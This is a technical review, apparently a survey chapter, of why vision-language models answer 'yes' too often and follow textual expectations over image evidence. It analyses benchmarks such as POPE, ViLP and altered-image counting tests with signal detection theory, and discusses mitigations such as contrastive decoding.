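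## Why do models say yes to questions about things that are absent?

Some of the first LVLMs answered yes to almost every question about whether an object was in an image. Their training data is a likely reason, because most of its questions were about things that were present. When researchers added training questions whose correct answer was no, this bias largely disappeared. Newer models give more balanced answers to simple questions about objects, but many still say yes too often when the answer depends on a small difference. Some methods for reducing the bias have made models say no too often.

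### People ask about what they can see

The imbalance appeared in research on visual question answering years before the first LVLMs. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) presented a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. The people who wrote the questions were looking at the images, so they rarely asked about things that were absent, such as a clock tower in a picture of a beach.

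*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) showed how much a program could gain from this. For questions in the dataset that began "Do you see a", always answering yes gave 87% accuracy, without reading the rest of the question or using the image. For questions that began "Is there a clock", the answer was yes 98% of the time. Other openings favored no, such as "Is the man standing", where the answer was no 69% of the time. A program trained on this data could therefore learn a different default answer for each kind of question, and for questions about whether something was present, the default was yes.

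To remove the shortcut, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the same question had a different answer. The workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions. The rest produced a dataset of about 1.1 million image-question pairs, with yes and no answers much more evenly balanced.

Three existing programs, trained on the old data, scored 54% to 60% on the old questions and 48% to 54% on the new ones. These scores cover all kinds of question, not only yes-or-no questions. A program that received no image also lost seven points on the new questions, so the old data had clearly encouraged guessing. Retraining the three programs on the same amount of balanced data raised their scores on the new questions by less than two points, which suggests that balanced answers alone did not make them much better at using images.

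The balanced data also deliberately left out questions that wrongly assume something is in the image. Goyal and colleagues told workers to choose only images for which the question made sense, so "What is the woman doing?" always came with a picture of a woman. A model could learn from this data that the answer to "Is there a clock?" is sometimes no, but it would get little training in rejecting a question with a false assumption.

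### How often did early LVLMs say yes?

Half of the correct answers in POPE are no, so a model that answered perfectly would say yes 50% of the time. These are the rates that Li and colleagues measured in 2023:

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 96.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA | 95.4% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.2% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
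| MiniGPT-4 | 54.8% | 64.1% | 66.7% |

On the random version, MultiModal-GPT's unrounded rate of 99.97% means that it said no to one question out of 3,000. Its accuracy was 50% and its F1 score was 66.7%, as for any program that always says yes. A program that always prints "no" would also be right half the time, but its F1 score would be zero, because it would find none of the objects. More generally, if a program ignores the image and says yes to a random share $q$ of the questions, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is $q$, so

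$$F_1 = \frac{q}{q + 1/2}$$

A program that always answers yes scores 66.7%, compared with 50% for one that flips a coin, although neither uses the image.

This also weakens one argument for POPE. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA about objects in four ways, such as "Is there a car in the image?" and "Can you see a car in the image?" Its F1 score stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, which they took as a sign that POPE is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR. But LLaVA was saying yes to nearly everything, so changing the wording could not affect the score much.

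According to Liu and colleagues, who built the LRV-Instruction dataset, none of these five models had trained on instructions designed to mislead them about an image. The lack of such training can't explain the bias alone, because MiniGPT-4 lacked it too and said yes only slightly more than half the time on the random version. MiniGPT-4's instruction data consisted of image descriptions, with no practice at answering questions, while LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl trained on the same GPT-4 conversations about images. Training on many questions about things that are present may create a stronger bias toward yes than training on no questions at all, but these models differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

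### Separating the willingness to say yes from the ability to tell

A model may say yes when asked about an absent object because it can't tell that the object is absent, or because it needs only weak evidence to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, distinguishes these two causes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory assumes an observer receives some evidence and reports a signal whenever the amount exceeds a threshold. On POPE, the evidence would be how strongly the model's internal vectors indicate that the object is there.

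The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of present objects that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of absent objects that get a yes. If $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (0 for 50%, about 1.64 for 95%), then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures the distance between the evidence for present objects and the evidence for absent ones, and is zero if the model can't tell them apart. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold for answering yes, relative to the midpoint between the two. If $c$ is negative, the model answers yes on weak evidence.

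On the random version of POPE, LLaVA's hit rate was 99.8%. The overall yes rate is the average of the two rates, so the false-alarm rate was $2 \times 95.37 - 99.80 = 90.9\%$. The $z$ values are 2.88 and 1.34, which gives a sensitivity of 1.54 and a criterion of −2.11. The same steps for other results give:

| Model and version of POPE | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
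| LLaVA, random | 99.8% | 90.9% | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| MiniGPT-4, random | 82.7% | 27.0% | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 93.9% | 16.5% | 2.52 | −0.29 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 93.3% | 44.6% | 1.64 | −0.68 |

LLaVA's accuracy was 54% and MiniGPT-4's was 78%, but their estimated sensitivities were almost the same. With its threshold at the midpoint, LLaVA would also have been right about 78% of the time, so most of its errors came from its bias toward saying yes. InstructBLIP had a more neutral threshold than LLaVA and was also better at telling present objects from absent ones.

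LLaVA's sensitivity is a rough estimate, because $z$ changes quickly when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. LLaVA said no to only three of the 1,500 objects labeled present. With one no instead of three, the sensitivity would be 1.87, and with six it would be 1.32. For a model that always says yes, both $z$ values are infinite and the formula gives no answer. A common correction adds half a yes to each count and one question to each total, which lowers LLaVA's sensitivity slightly, to 1.49. Labeling errors add uncertainty too. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "present" objects were absent, so some of LLaVA's hits were really false alarms. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for present and absent objects, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to check this.

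The criterion is also easy to misread. InstructBLIP's fell from −0.29 to −0.68 on the adversarial version, but its hit rate barely changed on the questions about present objects, which are the same in both versions. A simpler explanation than a greater willingness to say yes is that the threshold stayed where it was while the absent objects became harder to tell from present ones. That would shift the midpoint from which the criterion is measured.

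### When saying yes is the best guess

A low threshold is a good strategy if most questions are about things that are present. In signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})}$$

If present and absent objects are equally likely, $c^*$ is zero. For a model with LLaVA's sensitivity, a criterion of −2.11 would be best if about 96% of the objects in question were present. Goyal and colleagues found a similar figure, 98%, for "Is there a clock". The first LLaVA was not trained on their dataset, so the match only illustrates that training on questions whose answer is usually yes could produce a bias this large in a model that learns to predict the answers.

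A prompt can also shift a language model's threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested text-only models on judging whether an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". The average change across all comparisons was 1.19, while sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average. Changing the order of the answer options also moved the threshold, by 0.78 on average. A different prompt could therefore make the same model look more or less biased toward yes.

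### Training on questions with the answer no

Liu and colleagues tested the training explanation directly with LRV-Instruction, a set of about 400,000 examples covering 16 tasks. GPT-4 wrote the examples from text, as it had for LLaVA's data. It had more detail to work from because most of the images came from Visual Genome, where each photograph has captions for about 21 regions. The set also used charts and news photographs.

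About each image, GPT-4 wrote ordinary instructions and misleading ones. The misleading ones came in three kinds:

- Nonexistent objects: the instruction mentions something that is not in the image, such as a zebra in a picture of elephants.
- Wrong attributes: the object is there, but the description of it is false. In one example, a woman in the image is not wearing the blue pants and pink shirt in the instruction.
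- Wrong knowledge: the instruction changes a name, date, event or other fact from the caption of a chart or news photograph.

GPT-4 also wrote the correct answers, in no more than 30 words each. Ten annotators then checked a random sample of 500 examples and judged 91% of the instructions appropriate for the image and 85% of the answers acceptable. That error rate is fairly high for data meant to teach models not to make things up.

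Liu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on different mixtures of examples to test the effect of the misleading ones, and told it to answer yes or no. The table gives its accuracy on true and misleading instructions. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming the right answer was yes for the true instructions and no for the misleading ones.

| Training mixture (true to misleading) | Accuracy on true instructions | Accuracy on misleading instructions | $d'$ | $c$ |
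|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only true | 97% | 5% | 0.24 | −1.76 |
| 2 to 1 | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| 1 to 1 | 92% | 85% | 2.44 | −0.18 |
| 1 to 2 | 87% | 86% | 2.21 | −0.02 |
| Only misleading | 10% | 98% | 0.77 | +1.67 |

Liu and colleagues varied the balance of true and misleading instructions in a model's training data. The model said yes to almost everything when trained only on true instructions, and no to almost everything when trained only on misleading ones. An even mixture gave the best overall result. This is strong evidence that the balance of training examples can create a yes-bias.

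The thresholds leaned further toward yes than the mixtures justified. By the formula for the best criterion, the model trained on the even mixture behaved as if true instructions were about 1.6 times as common as misleading ones, and the model with twice as many misleading instructions behaved as if the two kinds were about equally common. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because MiniGPT-4 had already trained on many image-caption pairs, in which the text nearly always describes something that is there.

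The misleading examples seem to have made the model better at telling the two kinds of instruction apart, as well as moving its threshold. Going from the 2-to-1 mixture to the even one cut false yeses from 50% to 15% and lowered accuracy on true instructions by only three points. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.64, the same cut in false yeses would have lowered that accuracy to about 73%.

The model may have spotted the false claims partly from their wording. GPT-4 wrote the misleading instructions in response to a separate prompt, and the test instructions came from the same process. If GPT-4 phrased its false claims in a recognizable way, a model could learn to spot them without using the image. Testing the model without the images would show how much this mattered.

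Results on MME, a test that Liu and colleagues did not write, suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. After training on LRV-Instruction, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 53% to 58% on questions whose correct answer was yes and from 54% to 68% on those whose correct answer was no. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 62% to 69% and from 55% to 78%. If the models had only become more likely to say no, their accuracy on the yes questions would have fallen. However, the models had also trained on many new images and tasks, so the misleading instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

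Models were worse at rejecting false attributes than absent objects. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the accuracy of answers from 0 to 10. The trained model scored 8.9 on instructions about nonexistent objects and 6.5 on those with wrong attributes, while InstructBLIP scored 5.5 and 2.2. A model can reject a zebra by finding that the picture has none, but to reject a false claim that a woman is wearing blue pants, it has to find the woman and then notice what she is wearing.

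### The same model can be balanced on one test and biased on another

Models released soon after the first LLaVA did much better on POPE, and judging by their scores, the yes-bias looks almost solved. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 49.7% of the random questions and 57.9% of the adversarial ones.

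But they found that LLaVA-1.5 said yes far too often on three tests that require closer comparison, where the right answer was yes half the time. It said yes 95.4% of the time on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match images with captions that use the same words in a different order. Its yes rate was 92.0% on SugarCrepe, where the false captions differ slightly from the true ones, and 85.7% on NaturalBench, which pairs the same text with similar images. On MME, which has many questions about things such as landmarks and types of scene, it said yes too seldom, 42.3% of the time.

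How researchers choose the questions can even reverse the bias. Li and colleagues made a version of POPE in which a program, instead of people, identified the objects in COCO images. MiniGPT-4's yes rate on the random questions fell from 54.8% to 40.6%. Li and colleagues think the program picked out finer details, which would make the questions harder. The model seems to have missed more objects, since its hit rate fell from 83% to 64%.

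*HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports a similar spread across types of question. The right answer was yes for half of the questions, and the false questions paired things likely to occur together. The yes rate was 31% to 32% for attributes (such as whether a lemon is purple), 53% to 60% for relations and 80% to 81% for scenes. A general preference for the word "yes" would not produce such different rates. For one set of scene questions, the published figures imply a yes to about 96% of the false questions and only 66% of the true ones. The false scenes were chosen because they were plausible, so some of this apparent yes-bias must be a preference for plausible answers.

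### Can a change inside the model reduce the bias?

Chan and colleagues looked for a cause in LLaVA-1.5's attention. At every layer of the language model, each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each. The input has "system" tokens before the image, such as a start marker and a standing instruction. According to earlier research, these often receive over 70% of the attention although they contain little useful information.

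In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, Chan and colleagues set the attention to system tokens to zero and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. If $\alpha$ is the share of attention, the new share of the image is

$$\alpha'_{\text{image}} = \alpha_{\text{image}} + \alpha_{\text{system}} \cdot \frac{\alpha_{\text{image}}}{\alpha_{\text{image}} + \alpha_{\text{question}}}$$

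For example, if the system tokens had 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image would end up with about 67% and the question with 33%.

The table shows the results before and after the change. The sensitivities are calculated from the published yes rates and accuracies.

| Test | Yes rate | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 |
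| SugarCrepe | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 |
| NaturalBench | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| POPE, adversarial | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 |
| POPE, random | 49.7% → 42.0% | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 |
| MME | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 |

The yes rate fell on every test. Accuracy rose on the tests where the model had been saying yes too often and fell on the others. Chan and colleagues changed only the attention weights, so the experiment shows that attention in the late layers affects how readily this model says yes.

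They propose that attention to the system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of its input, and that the model defaults to yes when the summary is not enough to answer a question. If so, redirecting the attention should give the model finer detail and make it better at telling true from false. The sensitivities offer little support for this, since they rose slightly on POPE but stayed about the same or fell on the other tests. (SugarCrepe's estimates are the least certain, because its original hit rate was above 99%.) Redirecting the attention seems mainly to have raised the threshold for saying yes. Critics of contrastive decoding similarly argue that its gains on yes-or-no tests come from a shift in the yes rate.

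The experiment does provide evidence against another explanation, that models say yes because they pay too little attention to the image. On HallusionBench, moving the system tokens' attention only to the image lowered the yes rate from 89.8% to 65.8%. Moving it only to the question lowered the rate to 39.1% and gave higher accuracy (58.0% against 51.5%). These results come from one small 2023 model, and Chan and colleagues did not test whether the same change reduces invented objects in captions.

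The link between yes-bias and captions is unclear. Li and colleagues compared MiniGPT-4's captions with its answers on POPE. The model said yes to 961 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned, and it had mentioned only five of the 1,445 objects to which it said no. Most objects in a caption are really in the image, though, so yes is usually the right answer. Captions and answers can agree much less on invented objects. LLaVA-1.5 said no to nearly 40% of the objects it had invented in its own captions.

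### Do newer models still say yes too often?

Some newer models still lean toward yes. *VaPR* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, like LLaVA-1.5, said yes more often than no on NaturalBench. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), Rayeed, Ma and colleagues tested 18 open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. They showed each model pairs of animal photographs side by side and asked whether both photographs showed the same individual, which was true for half of the pairs. By the signal detection measure, 17 of the 18 models leaned toward yes.

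The bias grew stronger as the pairs became harder. The hardest set contained pairs of photographs of different animals that looked as similar as possible, and pairs of the same animal that looked as different as possible. On this set, 17 models did worse than chance, as did MegaDescriptor, a program built to identify individual animals. This suggests that the models were judging by overall resemblance.

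For this question, "yes" also means "the same", so a model that treats similar animals as one animal will give the same answers as a model biased towards the word "yes". Asking half of the questions the other way round ("Are these two different animals?") would help to tell the two apart. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a choice of word and the position of that word among the printed options. It tested ten leading models on moral dilemmas, without images, and found that biases in the form of the answer were widespread but varied between models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer rather than the verdict.

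POPE has the same weakness, since the correct answer for a present object is always yes. Rayeed and colleagues also tested only open models, so their results do not show whether the leading closed models have the same tendency.

Some models now answer "no" too often. After preference training, the *VaPR* models answered "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, and the largest shift was in a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. The paper attributes the shift to better perception and reasoning. But half of NaturalBench's correct answers are "yes", so better perception should bring the "yes" rate closer to 50%, not below it. At least part of the change was probably a new bias. Chan and colleagues' method also lowered the "yes" rate on MME, where it was already too low. Researchers who report only the share of absent objects that a model correctly rejects will miss this bias, because a model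 that always answers "no" gets a perfect score.

### Agreeing with false statements

Models can also fail to reject a false claim when the user presents it as a statement. Thube (2025, *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*) gave models an image and a plainly false statement, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear", and told them to answer only "TRUE" or "FALSE". LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "TRUE" to 78% of the false statements and Qwen-VL-chat to 75%.

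Thube also reversed true statements, for instance by replacing "left" with "right". A model that understood both versions would change its answer, but LLaVA-1.5 did so only 1.2% of the time and Qwen-VL-chat 3.1%. The samples were small (the published margin of error for LLaVA-1.5 implies fewer than a hundred statements), but the rates are so low that this doesn't matter much. Thube also tried telling the models to answer only from the image, changing the answers to "yes" or "no", and having the models reason before answering, but these changes did not solve the problem.

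CLIP and SigLIP, which are vision encoders paired with text encoders, accepted only 12% and 8% of the false statements, but they had an easier task. They cannot answer questions, so Thube had them score two statements against the image and counted the higher-scoring one as their choice. LLaVA-1.5 judged each statement separately, so a yes-bias could lead it to accept both "left" and "right", which CLIP and SigLIP could not do because they had to choose one.

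Thube blames instruction tuning that rewards models for being agreeable. Text-only models sometimes echo a user's opinion after training on human ratings, but LLaVA-1.5 was not trained on such ratings. It also differs from CLIP in nearly every respect, so comparing the two can't show that instruction tuning is the cause. Comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning would be a better test. The experiment with LRV-Instruction suggests a simpler possibility, that the models had seen few false statements in training and so had little practice at rejecting them.

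Thube then looked for the part of LLaVA-1.5 responsible for the error. He recorded the model's internal vectors while it correctly rejected a false statement and copied some of them into a run in which it had wrongly accepted one. This changed the answer to "FALSE" in 23% of the trials, most often when the vectors came from attention layers in the middle or later part of the model. Thube concludes that the model fails to combine image and text properly in those layers. However, the copied vectors may have carried the decision to say "FALSE" without any better information about the image, so the error may have begun earlier in the model.

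### Is negation a separate problem?

Asking both "Is there a dog in the image?" and "Is there no dog in the image?" should be a useful test, because the two questions have opposite right answers for the same image. A model that only prefers "yes" would say yes to both. A model that ignores the word "no" would also give the same answer to both, but that answer would depend on whether there was a dog.

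Thube's reversed statements are similar to this test, but they replace a relation with its opposite instead of using "not" or "no". A model must distinguish left from right to reject "The car is right of the truck", so a failure could come from weak spatial understanding, a yes-bias or both.

The multiple-choice test that Kamath and colleagues used is more informative about negation because none of its options is "yes", so a yes-bias can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o scored close to chance. Negation was also rare in the training text they examined. A model may therefore need practice that ordinary captions seldom provide, both in rejecting false claims about an image and in understanding sentences about what is missing from it.

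## When do models follow the text instead of the image?

When a model counts four legs on a dog that has five, it gives the answer most people would expect without looking at the picture. A preference for saying yes can't explain this mistake. Tests with altered images show that such expectations can outweigh clear visual evidence, even in some of the strongest models of 2025. Models also accept many more absent objects as present when the question assumes they are there. There is weaker evidence that models rely less on the image as an answer gets longer. The best-known method for subtracting the influence of the text seems to work mostly for other reasons.

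### What a model expects before it has the image

A language prior is what a model expects from the text alone. Researchers can measure it by running the model on the same text with and without the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses $P(a \mid Q)$ for the probability of answer $a$ given only the question $Q$, and $P(a \mid Q, I)$ for its probability given the image $I$ as well. For example, a model without an image might complete "The color of the banana is" with "yellow" 70% of the time. If adding a picture of a black banana lowers this to 2%, the image has overridden the prior. If the probability falls only to 60%, the model is still mostly following the text.

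Any language model will have such expectations, because its pretraining consists of predicting text from other text. Luo and colleagues note that freezing the language model often preserves its biases, and that the image-text data used for fine-tuning is several orders of magnitude smaller than the text used for pretraining. The first LLaVA, for instance, was trained on about 750,000 image-text examples. Pretraining on text explains where the expectations come from, but it does not show that the imbalance between text and images causes hallucinations. To test that, researchers would have to vary the ratio of text to images in training, which none of the experiments below did.

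### Pictures that contradict a familiar fact

Luo and colleagues built a test called ViLP in which the image often contradicts what the question's text suggests. It has 300 questions, each with three images and three one-word answers. A model can guess one of the answers from the text alone but needs the image for the other two. Most of the images needed for those two answers did not exist, so the researchers made them with image generators and checked them by hand.

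Each question begins with a true but distracting fact, as in "Camels have humps. Which animal in the image stores fat in its humps?" The three images show a camel, a horse and a tiger, all with humps. GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama answered "camel" every time.

People answered 98% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 66.17% correctly. GPT-4o's score equals 397 out of 600, so it appears to cover only the images that contradict the opening fact. GPT-4o therefore used the image in most cases but still got about a third wrong.

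The opening facts in ViLP's prompts make it harder to say why a model follows the text. A model might answer "camel" because of what it learned in pretraining or because the word "camels" is in the prompt, and ViLP does not separate the two. Some of the images may also be hard to recognize because they are so unusual.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, avoided this problem by asking neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models identified the unaltered subjects and gave the right counts. These are their average scores on the main questions:

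| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Altered car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.4% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The models' average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

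The high share of expected answers does not alone prove that the models relied on prior knowledge. Many of the alterations change a count by one, so a model that miscounted by one would often give the familiar number. Counting ability matters, because models trained specifically to count averaged 36.02%, about twice as much as the others.

Vo and colleagues got better evidence by changing the images. When they removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected but wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. So the models could count more of these things than their original answers suggested. But the share of other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to 27%.

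Writing the subject's name on the altered image, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another two to six percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias comes from text. But the patterned grids were new designs that the models could not have read about, and 43% of the answers still matched the pattern of the surrounding cells instead of the odd cell. Models can also form an expectation from the image itself, so "language prior" may be too narrow a name for some of these errors.

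Vo and colleagues also trained a probe to count legs from the vectors of vision encoders, and it was right 95.26% of the time. This suggests the encoders had captured the extra leg. But the five main models are closed, so the probe must have used encoders from other models.

The newer models GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave similarly biased answers. Larger models were also biased. Among the open Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models, the larger ones gave expected answers about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

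### When expectations help

Removing the prior altogether would be a mistake, because it can fill in what an image leaves unclear. A blurred shape beside a railway platform is probably a train. *LanP* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use the prior this way, with 170 images in which an object was blurred, tiny, partly hidden, or obscured by something like rain or darkness. Each image has one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

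GPT-4o scored 87% overall, with 94% on blurred objects and 78% on partly hidden ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 45% on partly hidden objects. Wu and colleagues conclude that many models' priors are too weak to help in these cases.

The low scores could have other causes. Many questions about partly hidden objects ask for a count, such as the number of horses when one stands behind another, and models are often bad at counting. The researchers also did not test the same objects without the surrounding scene, which would have shown how much the context helped. Still, the test is a useful check on any method that suppresses expectations, because such a method could improve answers about five-legged dogs but make a model worse at recognizing trains.

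### What happens as an answer grows

Each word a model writes in a caption becomes part of the input for the next one. Many researchers suspect that as the caption gets longer, the model relies more on these earlier words and less on the image.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, presented a correction method called LURE, which is based on three factors associated with invented objects. They measured each with a score:

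- Co-occurrence: for two objects $a$ and $b$, the number of descriptions that mention both, divided by the sum of the numbers that mention each. If 100 descriptions mention a table, 60 mention a chair and 40 mention both, the score is $40/(100+60) = 0.25$. A caption's score adds up these values for every invented object and each other object in the caption.
- Uncertainty: $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the object's word. A probability of 90% gives about 0.1, and one of 20% gives about 1.6.
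- Position: the place of the word divided by the length of the caption. The 80th word of 100 scores 0.8.

Captions with invented objects had higher co-occurrence scores, but this comparison is uninformative because the printed formula gives any caption without invented objects a score of zero. Models also tended to be uncertain about the invented objects and to mention them late in the caption. The uncertainty may be a symptom of unclear visual evidence rather than a separate cause, and the objects may come late because people and models usually mention the most obvious objects first. Zhou and colleagues also proved that less co-occurrence in the training data lowers the error rate, but only for a simplified mathematical model with two objects.

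To find out whether the image really loses influence, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, compared next-word probabilities one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5-7B first captioned an image. The researchers then gave the model the same caption without the image and recorded the probabilities it assigned at each step. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

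$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities with and without the image, and $M$ is their average. The divergence is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of likely words don't overlap. If "black" and "yellow" have probabilities of 80% and 20% with the image, and 10% and 90% without it, the divergence is about 0.40.

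Many tokens in the caption had a low divergence. Within a sentence, the first tokens depended more on the image, and later ones seemed to follow mainly from the preceding text. But the published curves cover only one image. Low divergence is also often harmless. For example, "of" is likely to follow "in front" whatever the image shows. The important comparison is between real and invented objects at the same point in a caption.

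Sun and colleagues also found that errors were more common late in captions, based on 16,000 InstructBLIP captions that people had checked. They suggest that early mistakes lead to related ones, and that models learn fixed patterns from instruction tuning. For example, LLaVA-1.5 often opens with "This image features" and later adds a paragraph starting "In addition to", a phrase that needs more objects after it even if none are left to describe.

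*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of earlier words more directly by changing them. A model continued captions from either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive details but no extra objects. With continuations of the same length, the detailed opening raised the share that contained an invented object from 20.0% to 31.7%. The share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. Earlier words can clearly affect later hallucinations, but the detailed opening may have led the model to name more objects without making each one much more likely to be invented.

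### Errors at the start of a phrase

In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divided LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images into short phrases and found that errors peaked at the start of each one. This pattern is more uneven than the steady rise in errors that a steady drift away from the image would produce. Their explanation is that the model has to choose something new to describe and match it to the image at the start of a phrase, after which the rest of the phrase is easier.

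This seems at odds with Sun and colleagues' observation that words near the start of a sentence depend most on the image. The two findings are compatible if the model chooses an object at the start of a phrase. It needs visual information to make that choice, and this is also when it can introduce an object that is not in the image. The words that follow may only elaborate on the choice.

Zhang and colleagues then used a small additional model to check each phrase as LLaVA wrote it, and had LLaVA try other opening words when a phrase scored badly. On the AMBER test, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, but LLaVA mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image (48.2%, down from 51.0%). Errors also spread less from one phrase to the next. These results support the idea that early choices matter, but the checks could have helped no matter where in the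 phrase the errors began.

### Does attention reveal a guess?

In *PAS* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory looked for signs of guessing in a model's attention weights. Their Prelim Attention Score measures how much the model attends to the words it has already written when it produces an object word. High scores were associated with invented objects. Clark (2026), in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, reports that the score can be calculated while a model answers, and that a score closer to zero means a hallucination is less likely.

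*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) concludes that a lack of visual attention does not cause object hallucination. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images, the amount of attention to the image in layers 20 to 27 was similar for real and invented objects, and in both cases the attention was concentrated on particular regions.

Both results can be true, because the model also attends to the system tokens and the request. When it names an invented object, it could attend more to the earlier words of its answer and less to the system tokens, with the image's share unchanged. Position may also contribute to the Los Alamos result, because invented objects tend to come late in an answer, when the model has more earlier words to attend to. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare real and invented objects at the same position.

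### Subtracting what the text suggests

If a model gives too much weight to its expectations, it might be possible to estimate them and subtract them. This is the idea behind contrastive decoding. Leng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on the true image $v$ and on a noisy copy $v'$, then combine the scores for each possible next word $w$:

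$$s_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,s(w \mid v) - \alpha\,s(w \mid v')$$

The weight $\alpha$ controls the strength of the contrast and is usually 1. Suppose that with the true image, the correct word scores 2.0 and the word the text suggests scores 2.2. With the noisy image they score 0.5 and 2.0. The new scores are

$$2 \times 2.0 - 0.5 = 3.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 2.2 - 2.0 = 2.4$$

so the correct word moves ahead. If these were the only two words, its probability would rise from 45% to 75%.

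The method works here because noise lowered the correct word's score by 1.5 and the expected word's by only 0.2. Chen and colleagues point out that it helps only when noise lowers the correct word's score more than the expected word's. If the noisy scores had been 1.9 for the correct word and 1.0 for the expected one, the new scores would have been 2.1 and 3.4, and the method would have made the error more likely.

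In an example from Leng and colleagues, adding noise to a picture of a black banana lowered LLaVA's score for "black" from 16.72 to 12.57 and raised its score for "yellow" from 11.27 to 14.74, as the method requires. They reported that the method improved F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points.

Subtraction can also give a nonsensical word a high score if that word scores very badly with the noisy image. The method therefore excludes any word whose probability with the true image is less than a tenth of the top word's. This rule, called the adaptive plausibility constraint, had a larger effect than intended.

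### Using a different image for the contrast

A noisy image may still show some of the original's content. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that captions written from noisy images shared over 30% of their image-related words with the ordinary captions. Subtracting the word scores produced from a noisy image would therefore weaken correct words too.

Zhao and colleagues used a completely different photograph for the contrast. If the start of a caption makes "computer" likely in any office scene, the word should score well with both photographs, and subtracting the scores will reduce its advantage. An object only in the true image should keep its advantage. With this change, the overlap in image-related words fell to about 0.11%.

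Removing all of the model's expectations would make the text incoherent, so the method first compares the next-word probabilities for the two images. If their Jensen-Shannon divergence is below 0.0001, the method treats the next word as a matter of grammar and leaves the scores unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the contrast.

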